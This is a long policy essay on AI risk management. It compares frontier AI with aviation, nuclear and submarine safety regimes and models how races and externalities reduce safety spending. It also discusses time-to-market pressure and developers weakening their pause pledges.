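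The US Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years between 1915 and 1963. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE certification program. Under the program, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by 2024. It lost one, the USS Scorpion, which lacked SUBSAFE certification because of schedule pressure, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer. Submarines also improved over this period, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

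The case for INPO is weaker, because federal regulation also changed in the same period and the most impressive figures come from the industry itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

The comparison also favors established industries by choosing careful ones, but age alone does not make an industry so. Offshore drilling is old and dangerous, yet its American trade association resisted mandatory safety management systems for years. The government announced a requirement only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which failed in the financial crisis of 2008. According to the commission, aviation and nuclear power improved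 because neither the public nor the government would have let them keep operating with many accidents.

### Whether the mechanisms would work for AI

The Air Commerce Act came only 23 years after the first powered flight, when scheduled passenger airlines had barely started, which weakens the objection that AI is too young for such rules. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, points out that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict requirements through decades of learning from failures. If AI follows the same path, its first rules will be crude, but that is no reason to wait for better ones.

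The speed of change is a bigger problem. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design, but a frontier developer may replace its model within months. INPO's job is also easier because it inspects a few familiar reactor designs at fixed sites. For this reason, AI Frontiers describes slow-changing industries such as nuclear power as a poor model for AI and suggests learning from financial trading, where a firm can lose millions in seconds.

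Kroll and colleagues offer a precedent from the technology industry itself. Google and other large platforms keep constantly changing services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its central tool is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 ≈ 43 minutes

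of downtime. A team that uses up its budget stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Engineers can change the software every day because the rule limits failures rather than fixing the design.

The error budget is a good answer to the claim that fast-moving software cannot have strict rules. But it works partly because outages cost the company money, and managers can still override it. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside forces such as regulation are needed where safety conflicts with a firm's interests. An error budget is also useless against rare catastrophes, since a company could stay within its budget every month until the disaster.

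Another objection to the comparison is that people deliberately attack AI systems. An AI safeguard may fail more often once someone publishes its weakness, whereas a metal part does not. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Any certificate for those safeguards could be out of date within days.

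But aviation has also faced adversaries. After the first American hijackings in 1961, the government put armed guards on flights, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a separate agency for aviation security. Computer security deals with attackers constantly, and AI Frontiers recommends applying one of the field's methods to AI: assessing the strength of the attacker and of the defenses separately. These precedents suggest that continual defense is better than one-time approval, though expectations should be modest, since well-funded companies still get hacked.

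General-purpose AI models also have more uses than a developer can test, whereas the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. Kroll and colleagues reply that no component is safe or unsafe on its own, so assessors should examine the whole system in use, including the people and incentives around it. One of their examples is software that decided which patients should get extra care. It used past healthcare costs to estimate medical need, and because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, it underestimated how ill they were. An assessor could have caught this by asking what the software measured, without knowing what else the same technique could be used for.

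That approach suits deployers, who know what they are using a model for. It helps less with hazards that arise before anyone has chosen a use, such as the theft of a model. Developers also use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that formal rules for decisions about internal use may be largely absent.

An INPO for AI would also face a legal obstacle. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought an oil industry version was feasible partly because companies need federal permission to drill offshore, and the government could make membership a condition. American AI developers need no comparable permission to train or release a model. The commission also worried that inspectors from rival companies would see trade secrets, and that cooperation could lead to antitrust claims. Frontier AI developers would have both problems.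 Independent incident investigation would be easier to copy because it doesn't require a license for every model or inspections by competitors.

### Measuring severe risks

Critics of the comparison also say that AI's accident record is too short for proper risk estimates. According to Ziosi and colleagues, incident databases depend heavily on voluntary reports and tend to cover events that attract publicity. Even a complete database could not show how often to expect a kind of event that has not happened yet.

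Nuclear power had the same problem. Wallace notes that American reactors ran for 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island without a major accident, which sounds reassuring but proves little. If the yearly chance of an accident is p, the chance of n clean years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

as the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record. For 400 reactor-years this is 0.75% a year, so a fleet of 100 reactors could have had an accident every 16 months. British regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Showing from experience alone that a plant stays below that limit would take about 30,000 accident-free plant-years.

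Nuclear engineers therefore build their estimates from parts. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. As an invented example, suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the risk is about 11 in 10,000, and an analyst who forgets the flood gets a precise estimate that is about eleven times too low. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators and much of the other electrical equipment.

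Established fields can get risk estimates wrong even when their experts have more accurate ones. *Reflections on safety* reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

AI risk is still harder to measure, because engineers have failure records for thousands of pumps and nothing similar for AI safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that test results can change with small differences in wording or in the tools a model has. Developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold can show that a model could help with an attack, but not how likely an attack is, since that also depends on who wants to carry one out and what else they need.

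Another workaround is to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the previous model or a competitor's. But if each release is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases can raise the risk by 63%.

Some researchers are adapting the nuclear approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divide an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each step without AI, and then use test scores to estimate how much AI helps. Because the chances are multiplied together, small errors at each step can produce a large error in the result. For example, an attack with three steps that each succeed half the time succeeds 12.5% of the time overall. If AI is estimated to raise each step to 70%, the total becomes 34%, but if the right figure is 80%, the total is 51%.

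Kroll and colleagues prefer to avoid such probabilities by using STAMP, a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, identify the conditions that could lead to them, and trace who or what is supposed to control those conditions. For the refund agent, one loss is a huge payout to fraudsters, and the condition is that the agent can keep paying while nobody is watching. The retailer's daily cap removes that condition, whatever the probability of fraud. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP works as well for systems that learn their behavior from data.

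Campos and colleagues want developers to state a numerical risk tolerance. Kroll and colleagues disagree, partly because they fear that a threshold can make a risk look acceptable when managers have merely decided to accept it. But without any estimate of likelihood, a company with fifty known hazards has little basis for deciding which to fix first. A rough number with a realistic margin of error seems better than none, as long as the company doesn't treat it as proof of safety.

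### Not knowing how and not trying

"AI companies don't know how to manage these risks" and "AI companies don't try" are different claims, and each is true of some parts of the work. Ziosi and colleagues go through the risk management cycle and sort about 40 open problems by cause. About a fifth of the problems reflect a lack of scientific consensus, mostly in risk analysis. Nearly half arise because AI fits badly with established methods. Almost a third are failures to carry out things that experts already agree on. Examples from each stage show the difference:

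| Stage | Methods still missing | Agreed steps often not taken |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Limits on risk that relate to actual harm | Listing foreseeable misuses |
| Identification | Ways to find dangers with no precedent | Looking at how people use a model as well as what it can do |
| Analysis | Tests that predict real-world harm | Independent outside assessment |
| Evaluation | A way to add up very different risks | Consistent thresholds across companies |
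| Mitigation | Lasting removal of dangerous abilities | Incident reports that lead to fixes |

The shares are only a rough guide, because one missing method can matter more than ten neglected steps. The paper also leaves out most of risk governance, where companies' written frameworks fall furthest short of the best practice among their peers. Including it would probably have added to the things companies know how to do but don't. Companies sometimes skip an agreed step for reasons other than carelessness. Outside assessment, for example, costs money and can expose secrets, and a company that pays for it may gain no advantage over one that doesn't.

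Older industries had failures both from skipping available tests and from not yet understanding a danger. Massengill could have tested its elixir for toxicity but checked the taste instead. The British makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, did test their aircraft, but engineers did not yet understand how quickly repeated pressurization would weaken the cabin. After two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, the authorities grounded the aircraft. Investigators repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until it burst. A redesigned Comet entered airline service in 1958.

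When nobody knew how to make an aircraft safe, it stayed on the ground while somebody paid to find out. An AI company that cannot estimate a severe risk can usually release its model anyway. A lack of safety methods can explain why developers cannot prove that their models are safe, but not why they spend little on safety, because a company that lacks methods has more research to pay for.

Demanding proof that nobody can yet provide also does harm. While the United States went decades without licensing a new reactor, it kept burning coal, and the pollution killed far more Americans than nuclear power did. Requiring similar proof for frontier models could delay useful medicines or better defenses against hackers. This is a serious argument against automatically banning any model whose risks nobody can measure, but a much weaker excuse for failing to list foreseeable misuses or let outsiders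 check a model, since companies could do both now without new science.

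## Competition and harms that fall on others

A company may skip a safety step it knows how to take because most of the benefit would go to other people, or because a rival would get ahead in the meantime. The first reason can lead even a company with no competitors to neglect harm to others, though people often blame competition for both.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. The harm to patients is an externality because they neither made nor bought the model, and the developer may never have to pay for that harm. The developer would therefore have little financial reason to prevent the attack, even if it had no competitors.

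Companies are in a race when there is a prize for arriving early, such as customers who stay with the first good product. Time and money spent on safety reduce a company's chance of winning, so racing companies can underspend on safety even when each accident hurts only the company that caused it.

Economists call both problems market failures, because companies that act sensibly in their own interest leave people worse off overall than they could be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also discusses market failures and the trade-off developers face between speed and safety.

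Some losses to bystanders are not market failures in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online labour platform where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Much of what the writers lost was money that their clients saved. Their loss raises a question of fairness, but it differs from the attack on the hospital, which destroys value that nobody else gains.

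### When others bear part of the harm

An invented example shows how much an externality can matter. A company is about to release a model with an expected harm of $10 billion. Spending s billion dollars on safety reduces the expected harm to $10e^(−s) billion, so each dollar helps less than the one before.

Society pays for both the safety work and the remaining harm, so its total cost is

s + 10e^(−s)

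This is lowest when one more dollar spent on safety prevents exactly one dollar of harm, which happens when 10e^(−s) = 1. The best s is therefore ln 10, or about $2.3 billion.

A company that bears only a share a of the harm minimizes s + 10ae^(−s) instead, so it spends ln(10a). If it bears a fifth, it spends ln 2, or about $0.7 billion. If it bears a tenth or less, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar spent on safety, which prevents ten dollars of harm, saves the company at most one dollar.

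| Share of harm the company bears | Safety spending ($bn) | Remaining harm ($bn) | Total cost to society ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Half | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| A fifth | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| A tenth or less | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Even without competitors, a company could bear only a small part of the harm it causes, because it can't lose more than it owns. A 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $10 billion, but a company with $20 billion in assets would be bankrupt after paying a fifth of the damage, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion.

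### When a rival is close behind

Now suppose the company bears all of the harm but has a competitor. Each $1 billion it spends on safety delays the launch, which sends $4 billion of sales to the competitor. The company therefore treats each billion of safety spending as costing $5 billion, and minimizes 5s + 10e^(−s). It again spends ln 2, or about $0.7 billion, on safety.

The company spends as little as the one that bore a fifth of the harm, but for a different reason. The lost sales aren't a cost to society, because the competitor gains them. If both companies spent the extra billion, neither would fall behind. In general the company spends

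ln(10a ÷ (1 + m))

or nothing if that is negative, where m is the sales it loses to the competitor for each dollar of safety. A company that bears a fifth of the harm and also loses four dollars of sales per dollar of safety spends nothing. Making it pay for all the harm would raise its spending only to $0.7 billion, and so would an agreement that stopped the race. It would take both to reach $2.3 billion.

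*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which accidents hurt only the team that takes the risk. Careful teams bear an extra cost and move more slowly than careless ones. To illustrate, suppose that the faster team wins, that two equally fast teams have even chances, and that a careless winner has a 30% chance of losing the prize in an accident. Two careful teams can each expect half the prize, while a careless team with a careful rival can expect 70%. If both are careless, each can expect only 35%, but a team that became careful on its own would get nothing.

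The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a capability c, how fast it could build powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level determines the probability of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

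In the simplest case, capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, losers get nothing whether or not there is a disaster, and the winner's safety level, s, is its chance of avoiding disaster. If every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team. If it went higher, the second team could drop all its precautions and win. The average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/n, and the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

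Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach the same conclusions more generally. Extra teams can increase the danger, and teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities increases it too. This is because a leader that knows its lead is tiny gives up nearly all its precautions, while teams that don't know these capabilities keep some.

This analysis makes the bleak assumptions that one winner takes everything, every precaution slows a team down, and nobody can respond to what the others do. In practice, AI companies can all sell their products at once, and some safety work improves those products. But rivals can test each other's public models as soon as they come out, so the case in which teams know each other's capabilities may be the more realistic one.

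### Whether a shared disaster stops a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the risk of a disaster gives racing companies no reason to slow down, however large the disaster and even if it would ruin them too. The simplest case has two companies and a launch that carries the same risk whoever makes it. A company that expects its rival to launch faces that risk either way, so its decision depends only on the advantage of being first, not on the size of the disaster.

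That reasoning assumes that a company can't change what its rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which it can. Two companies advance their technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk depends on whichever company is further ahead. A company wants to continue while another month of development raises its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. If a month adds 3% to profits and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the company continues. Once the chance passes 3%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

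If each company can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past a definite limit, which is at least as far as a monopolist would go. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, or if each company has too little trust that the other is rational, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt a company to wait for its rival to stop first.

In these models, a company may therefore cut its precautions when it learns how capable a rival is, but it can stop when it knows that a rival has stopped. This suggests that letting outsiders verify what companies are doing matters more here than publishing how good their AI systems are.

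Fudenberg and Koh begin with comments that fit their model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce.

### How much each cause contributes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of harms that fall on others, using a model of three frontier developers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. Faster research brings the prize closer but leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe.

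A developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the risk enough. The required reduction, measured on the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr instead of r because each developer counts only its own share of the risk it adds. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the requirement is 8.25% a month. Under a common rule that binds all three it would be just r, or 0.25%.

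Gan then removes one cause at a time:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with each developer counting only its share of the risk | 50% | 75% |
| Race, but each developer counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No race, but each developer counts only its share | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all developers | 0.06% | 6% |

Neither cause alone comes close to producing the full race. As in the invented example, each makes the other worse, so how much of the improvement is attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule if done first but only 39% if done second, an average of 65%.

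These percentages are estimates that depend on the model's assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes most of the other inputs and sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces a 50% research share, so the contest's large role follows partly from that choice. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%. The model also counts only what the developers would lose. Including the harm to everyone else would make the externality larger.

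In this model too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the total risk at a given pace does not depend on how many developers there are. The chance falls to its level under the common rule if every developer publishes its capability findings at once, because nobody can then get ahead. Real companies are unlikely to do this, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

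### What more safety research would displace

A frontier developer that wants more computing power for safety research must take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options for a single regulated developer. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive but does not delay new models. Taking it from capability research gives the developer more time to learn about safety, but everyone waits longer for better models.

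The scenario starts with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the period, the developer can nearly triple safety's share, to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if most of the extra safety work is done early, while there is still time to use its results.

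In this scenario, taking computing power from customers is cheaper if they can use the power that becomes free once capability research ends. If they can't, some of the extra power should come from research. If research uses more than about 64% of computing power, slowing it is cheaper in either case. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal work as well as research, so the research share may be below 64%. If it is higher, the cheapest way to get computing power for safety is to slow research, the activity a racing company least wants to cut.

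The developer Gan describes faces a deadline but no rivals. In a real race, a company that cuts capability research falls behind, and one that cuts service to customers loses revenue and possibly the customers too. The cut that harms society least may therefore still look expensive to the company.

### Bombers, airlines and reactors

The Cold War combined a race with an externality. The United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air so that a Soviet attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. In 1968, one carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland and spread radioactive material over the ice. Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, bore part of the risk but had little say over the flights.

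Commercial companies offer better evidence on spending. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Competition could therefore harm safety by reducing profits. But the correlation doesn't prove that low profits cause accidents, since a badly run airline might both lose money and crash more often. Accident rates also continued to fall after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1978.

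*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that the owners of AI start-ups probably worry about the company's survival as well as the race, and that this pushes their precautions against rare disasters even further below the efficient level. This is plausible for a small firm that might soon run out of money, and it fits Rose's finding about small airlines. It is less convincing for a company with as much cash as Anthropic.

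But even companies with enough cash to avoid bankruptcy can be under pressure from investors. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. Frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that money, and investors who pay extremely high prices for their shares will expect ever better models.

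Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that a stronger profit motive does not always make companies less safe. When American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the reactors that utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved.

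A likely reason is that an emergency shutdown stops a reactor from earning money. Owners who could keep the profit from running more hours therefore had more reason to prevent everyday faults. Federal inspectors and the industry's own inspectors also continued to visit, whoever owned the plant. The study provides less evidence about meltdowns, which are too rare to compare between owners.

Experience in these industries suggests that the profit motive supports safety when an accident interrupts the owner's income and outsiders keep checking. This is encouraging for AI faults that make a product unreliable. It is less encouraging for misuse, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital may keep working for everyone else, leaving the company's income uninterrupted.

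### Weakened pledges to pause

Several frontier developers said they would pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds without adequate safeguards, a promise that would be hard to keep in a race. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

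The timing fits the race explanation. A company gives up much more by pausing when its models approach the threshold and rivals are close behind than it does by promising to pause while the danger is years away. Anthropic's revised policy, under which it will no longer hold back alone for lack of safety methods, refers to this problem almost directly.

Four competitors all changed their commitments in the same direction, which would be unlikely if each were only correcting its own technical mistakes. Explanations besides competition are still possible, since a company may have found its old threshold too vague to apply or learned that a model was less dangerous than expected. The reviewers also aren't neutral.

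One company's restraint can reduce the risk of catastrophe, at least in Gan's model of three developers. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The company would still gain by speeding up again, which makes a promise to stay slow hard to keep.

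### The slowdown that depended on everyone

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, leaders of rival companies agreed publicly that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk among them. The leading developers could have slowed down at any time, but their proposals depended on cooperation and, to some extent, on government.

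Amodei wanted governments to help coordinate common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He thought the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and, hardest of all, a general slowdown or pause. He argued that the speed limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage because progress would still be fairly fast.

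Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", since safety measures have significant costs. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules before addressing safety. Companies took some steps alone. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said it would do the same, and it briefly paused some of its training. But none of the executives offered a lasting slowdown that didn't depend on what other companies did.

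Companies would behave this way if each wanted to stop only when its rivals stopped, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. A company that never intended to slow down would also behave this way, because it can safely promise to slow down if everyone else agrees to when it expects that they won't. The proposals could also benefit the largest companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful labs setting the rules under an antitrust waiver.

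Outside critics doubted that the plan would work. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic". The Trump administration feared losing America's lead over China, and a binding rule for American companies would not remove that competition.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary, one-page agreement to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

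The accord could make companies safer at a given speed, but it does not limit that speed. Gan estimates that without a limit, if all three developers raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would also race harder. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. The numbers depend on the scenario, but based on these estimates, safety work seems worth requiring even if nobody can stop the race.

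### When reputation protects people

Even without rules, companies have a reason to care about safety, because dangerous products can drive customers away. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, add that a good safety record can attract talented staff and that some safety research makes products more useful. In the invented example, if losing customers raises the company's share of the harm from a fifth to a half, its safety spending rises from $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion.

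Competition can encourage companies to prevent harm to their customers. A shopper who is wrongly refused a refund can buy from another shop next time, so a retailer with many competitors has more reason to fix its refund agent than one with none. Safety also doesn't seem to prevent commercial success, since Anthropic has the best grade in the AI Safety Index and large revenue.

Reputation gives companies the strongest reason to invest in safety when the victims are customers, the harm is visible soon, people can trace it to the company responsible, and customers can switch to a competitor. Airlines meet these conditions well. A crash is public, investigators establish the cause, and passengers can choose another carrier.

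The safety research that AI companies publish suggests that they respond to such incentives. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, at 39%, was about using human feedback in training, which keeps chatbots from insulting users and also makes them more helpful. None was mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems, or about controlling a model that its developer cannot trust. But 24% tried to explain what happens inside models, which few customers pay for directly, so commercial usefulness doesn't explain all of this research. The count is also old and omits unpublished work.

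Reputation is much weaker protection against the frontier-model hazards that worry people most. If hackers use a model to attack a hospital, nobody may discover which model they used, and the developer's customers may not care. A rare disaster may not happen for years, during which a careless company looks just as safe as a careful one. And if a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the loss of future customers hardly matters to it.

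Mills notes that frontier developers have to keep clients from switching to models with freely downloadable weights, which can be cheaper to run and which some clients consider safer. A company that delays a release for testing may lose clients to these models before anyone learns whether the testing was necessary.

Companies in the same industry also share part of their reputation, as nuclear utilities learned after Three Mile Island. A careless AI company could likewise damage the whole industry's reputation while bearing only part of the damage, so reputational harm is partly an externality.

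## Time-to-market pressure

Time-to-market pressure is pressure inside a firm to release a product by a set date, even if checks are unfinished. It comes from release dates that executives choose before anyone has tested the product, bonuses for launching on time, and budgets that product teams control. Some safety work would pay for itself because the company that skips it suffers most of the harm. Companies may still skip it if the people who decide have more to lose from a late release than from an accident.

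Competition is one cause of this pressure, since managers may bring a release date forward when a rival is about to launch. But deadlines also come from the financial year, a trade fair or a promise to investors. Schedule pressure also affects organisations with no commercial rivals, such as the US Navy, where it kept the USS Scorpion from getting its safety certification.

Time-to-market pressure can lead managers to skip testing that would benefit their company. In an invented example, a chatbot needs another month of testing, which would cost the company $200,000 in lost sales. Without the testing, there is a 2% chance of an incident that would cost the company $20 million, so the testing saves an expected $400,000, twice its cost. But the product manager loses a $50,000 bonus if the launch is late. An incident would cost the manager perhaps $150,000 in future pay, an expected loss of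 only $3,000, so the manager launches on time.

The race models leave out this conflict because they treat each company as a single decision-maker. Making the company pay for more of the harm would not change the decision unless the company also changed the manager's bonus or let someone else decide.

### How a fixed date squeezes safety work

Much safety testing cannot start until the product is nearly finished, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. Suppose a company plans 14 weeks to build a model, four to test it and two to fix what the tests find. If building takes 17 weeks and the release date stays fixed, three weeks remain for testing and fixing instead of six.

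In general, if building was supposed to take a share b of the schedule and overruns by a fraction x, the safety work loses

bx ÷ (1 − b)

of its time. In the example, b is 0.7 and x is about 0.21, which gives one half. If building takes up 90% of the schedule, an overrun of just 10% wipes out 90% of the time for safety.

Testers who are short of time keep the automated tests that can run overnight and drop slower ones, such as having outside experts look for unforeseen dangers.

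Late testing also finds problems when they are hardest to fix. At the design stage, an engineer can decide in an afternoon that an agent will never have access to customers' passwords. A week before launch, other features may depend on that access, sales staff may have promised those features to clients, and any change means repeating earlier tests. ISO/IEC's Guide 51 ranks design changes above guards and warnings, but a team that finds a hazard late usually has time only for a guard or a warning.

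The benefit of safety work is hard to see. Tests that find nothing look like wasted time, and when engineers fix a fault, nobody can prove that it would have caused an accident. The sales lost to a late launch, by contrast, show up in that quarter's results. *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), a post by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warns that shortcuts meant to be taken only once can become habits. Because rushed launches usually go well, a company can easily conclude that rushing is safe. If each rushed launch carries a 2% chance of an incident, the chance that ten in a row go well is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

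### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The broadest evidence about this pressure comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. In these studies, researchers questioned or observed people who work on AI in industry about responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025.

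Many of the studies describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. The teams especially lack designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users, whose jobs are often insecure. Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to the main model first, which leaves few people with the skills to test it for fairness. Senior managers who could hire for responsible AI often hire for product development instead. Practitioners take on work beyond their formal roles to fill the gaps, and some burn out.

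Responsible AI staff often have little time because they must work within schedules and budgets that model developers or product teams set. Practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they could check systems for bias only superficially, although they knew how to do deeper analyses. Leaders often resist proposals for safety work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees avoid responsible AI work and choose projects with more resources.

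Several studies found that start-ups have even more trouble than large companies making room for safety work. One from 2021 reported that people at small firms understood why they should test their models for bias, but had little room to do so while struggling to keep the business alive. Large companies can at least have a team dedicated to such work.

Practitioners also worry that when they lack time, they may fill in the required documents without changing the product, and that companies may run fairness tests just for show. This work still costs money, so a company's safety budget can overstate how much protection it buys.

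Deng and colleagues also found signs of improvement. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe individuals testing for fairness on their own initiative, often after a public scandal, while later studies describe regular procedures and specialist jobs. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets, which reduces the conflict between what the company needs and what it rewards.

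This literature provides much better evidence that the pressure exists than of how strong it is. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI have a reason to think their company should spend more on it, and staff in most other departments would probably also say they need more people. The review counts papers that mention a problem, so a paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of a thousand executives. Researchers could measure the effect of time pressure by giving similar teams the same faulty model, allowing some teams one week and others four, and comparing how many faults they find.

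All nine researchers are also part of the field, having published studies that met the review's criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research. Most of the 161 studies examined older kinds of AI that classify or predict, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review calls for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic because so little exists.

Even so, different researchers have heard similar accounts for six years, and practitioners describe specific constraints, such as a product team's timetable, as well as general frustration. The pressure is probably common in companies that build AI products, but nobody knows how many accidents it causes.

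A smaller study suggests that deployers are in a hurry too. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI in their core business. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Six said that a lack of time or resources limited their testing for bias. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But if clients are rushing too, a rushed developer cannot count on them to catch what it missed.

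### Compressed testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The evidence on frontier developers consists mainly of a few incidents, and the best-documented ones come from OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It also wrote a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first major test of that policy.

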